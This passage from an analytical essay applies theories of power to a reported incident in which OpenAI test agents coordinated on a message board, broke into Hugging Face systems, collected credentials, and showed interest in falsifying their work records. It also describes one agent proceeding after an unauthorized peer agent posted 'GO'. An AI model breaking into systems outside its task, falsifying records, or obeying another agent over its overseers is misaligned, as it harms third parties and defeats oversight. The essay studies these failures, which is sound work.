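However, the agents' goals depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up. In later tests with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A will that mostly disappears when somebody changes the setup is weak. But among tens of thousands of agents, several could still misbehave even at a hundredth of the original rate.

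An agent may also obey another agent that has no right to command it. One agent hesitated, writing that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task. Another agent, which nobody had authorized to give orders, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, noting that authorization had arrived. In 1906 a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a captain's uniform, took charge of some soldiers in the street, and had them arrest the mayor of Köpenick, near Berlin, while he took the town's money. The soldiers obeyed because they believed in the authority of officers, and the first agent behaved as if it had a similar belief.

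Dahl's definition avoids the question of belief because it depends only on whether the agent would have acted differently without the message. Unlike with Voigt's soldiers, researchers could test this by restarting the agent from the same point 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. If it went ahead 90 times with the message and 20 times without, the message would have made a large difference.

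The same exchange is relevant to Lukes's idea of independent judgement. Psychologists look for this in children by asking whether hitting someone would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Most children say it would still be wrong, though they accept that a teacher can allow talking in class. The hesitant agent treated breaking into another company's computers like talking in class, as something permission could make acceptable. The agents that refused may have thought it would be wrong even with permission. To check, researchers could tell them that OpenAI had approved the break-in and see whether they still refused.

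Lukes would more naturally look for power at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings, or failed to act on them. One of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI also had monitoring software that it thinks would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not switched the software on for these tests. By the standard Lukes applied to the drug company, OpenAI could have found out.

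But Lukes also assumes that power serves the interests of whoever holds it, and the break-in delayed OpenAI's own research. The company was more like a chemical firm that negligently lets a tank leak onto its neighbours but doesn't rule them. How far its managers were responsible depends partly on what they knew in June. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with an earlier security incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check this, because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of earlier incidents.

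Emerson's theory explains why the agents' power didn't last. They depended on OpenAI for every second of computing time, while OpenAI barely depended on any of them. By the morning of 12 July, the day after the break-in, the runs of all the main coordinators had ended and activity was falling. But Emerson's formula doesn't account for whether the stronger party knows there is a problem. OpenAI could not use its advantage deliberately until its security staff noticed one on 19 July.

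Mann's account of interstitial emergence also fits surprisingly well. The agents' network grew in a gap in OpenAI's controls and developed its own rules, and OpenAI had to reorganize its research afterwards. But everything the network ran on belonged to others, whereas the Hanseatic League had its own ships, which it needed to defeat the king of Denmark.

Foucault's theory doesn't require anybody to hold power, but it does predict that those who think they may be watched will police themselves, as prisoners do when they think an inspector may be in the tower. The agents thought the scoring software would examine the record of their work, yet at least a fifth of those in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in falsifying the record, like the bank employees who faked keyboard activity.

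The incident is hardest to reconcile with Bales's expectation that limited goals lead to modest behaviour. The agents only had to pass a test, yet some abandoned their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of seeking power to do things, and it harmed another company. Bales acknowledged that many systems with limited goals might together behave like one system with an unlimited goal, but set that case aside as needing its own paper.

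The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks such investigations should answer, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether training caused their behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered the second question by finding that one of the training runs that produced the main model had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. If so, the agents' goals came partly from OpenAI, even though nobody there had chosen them.
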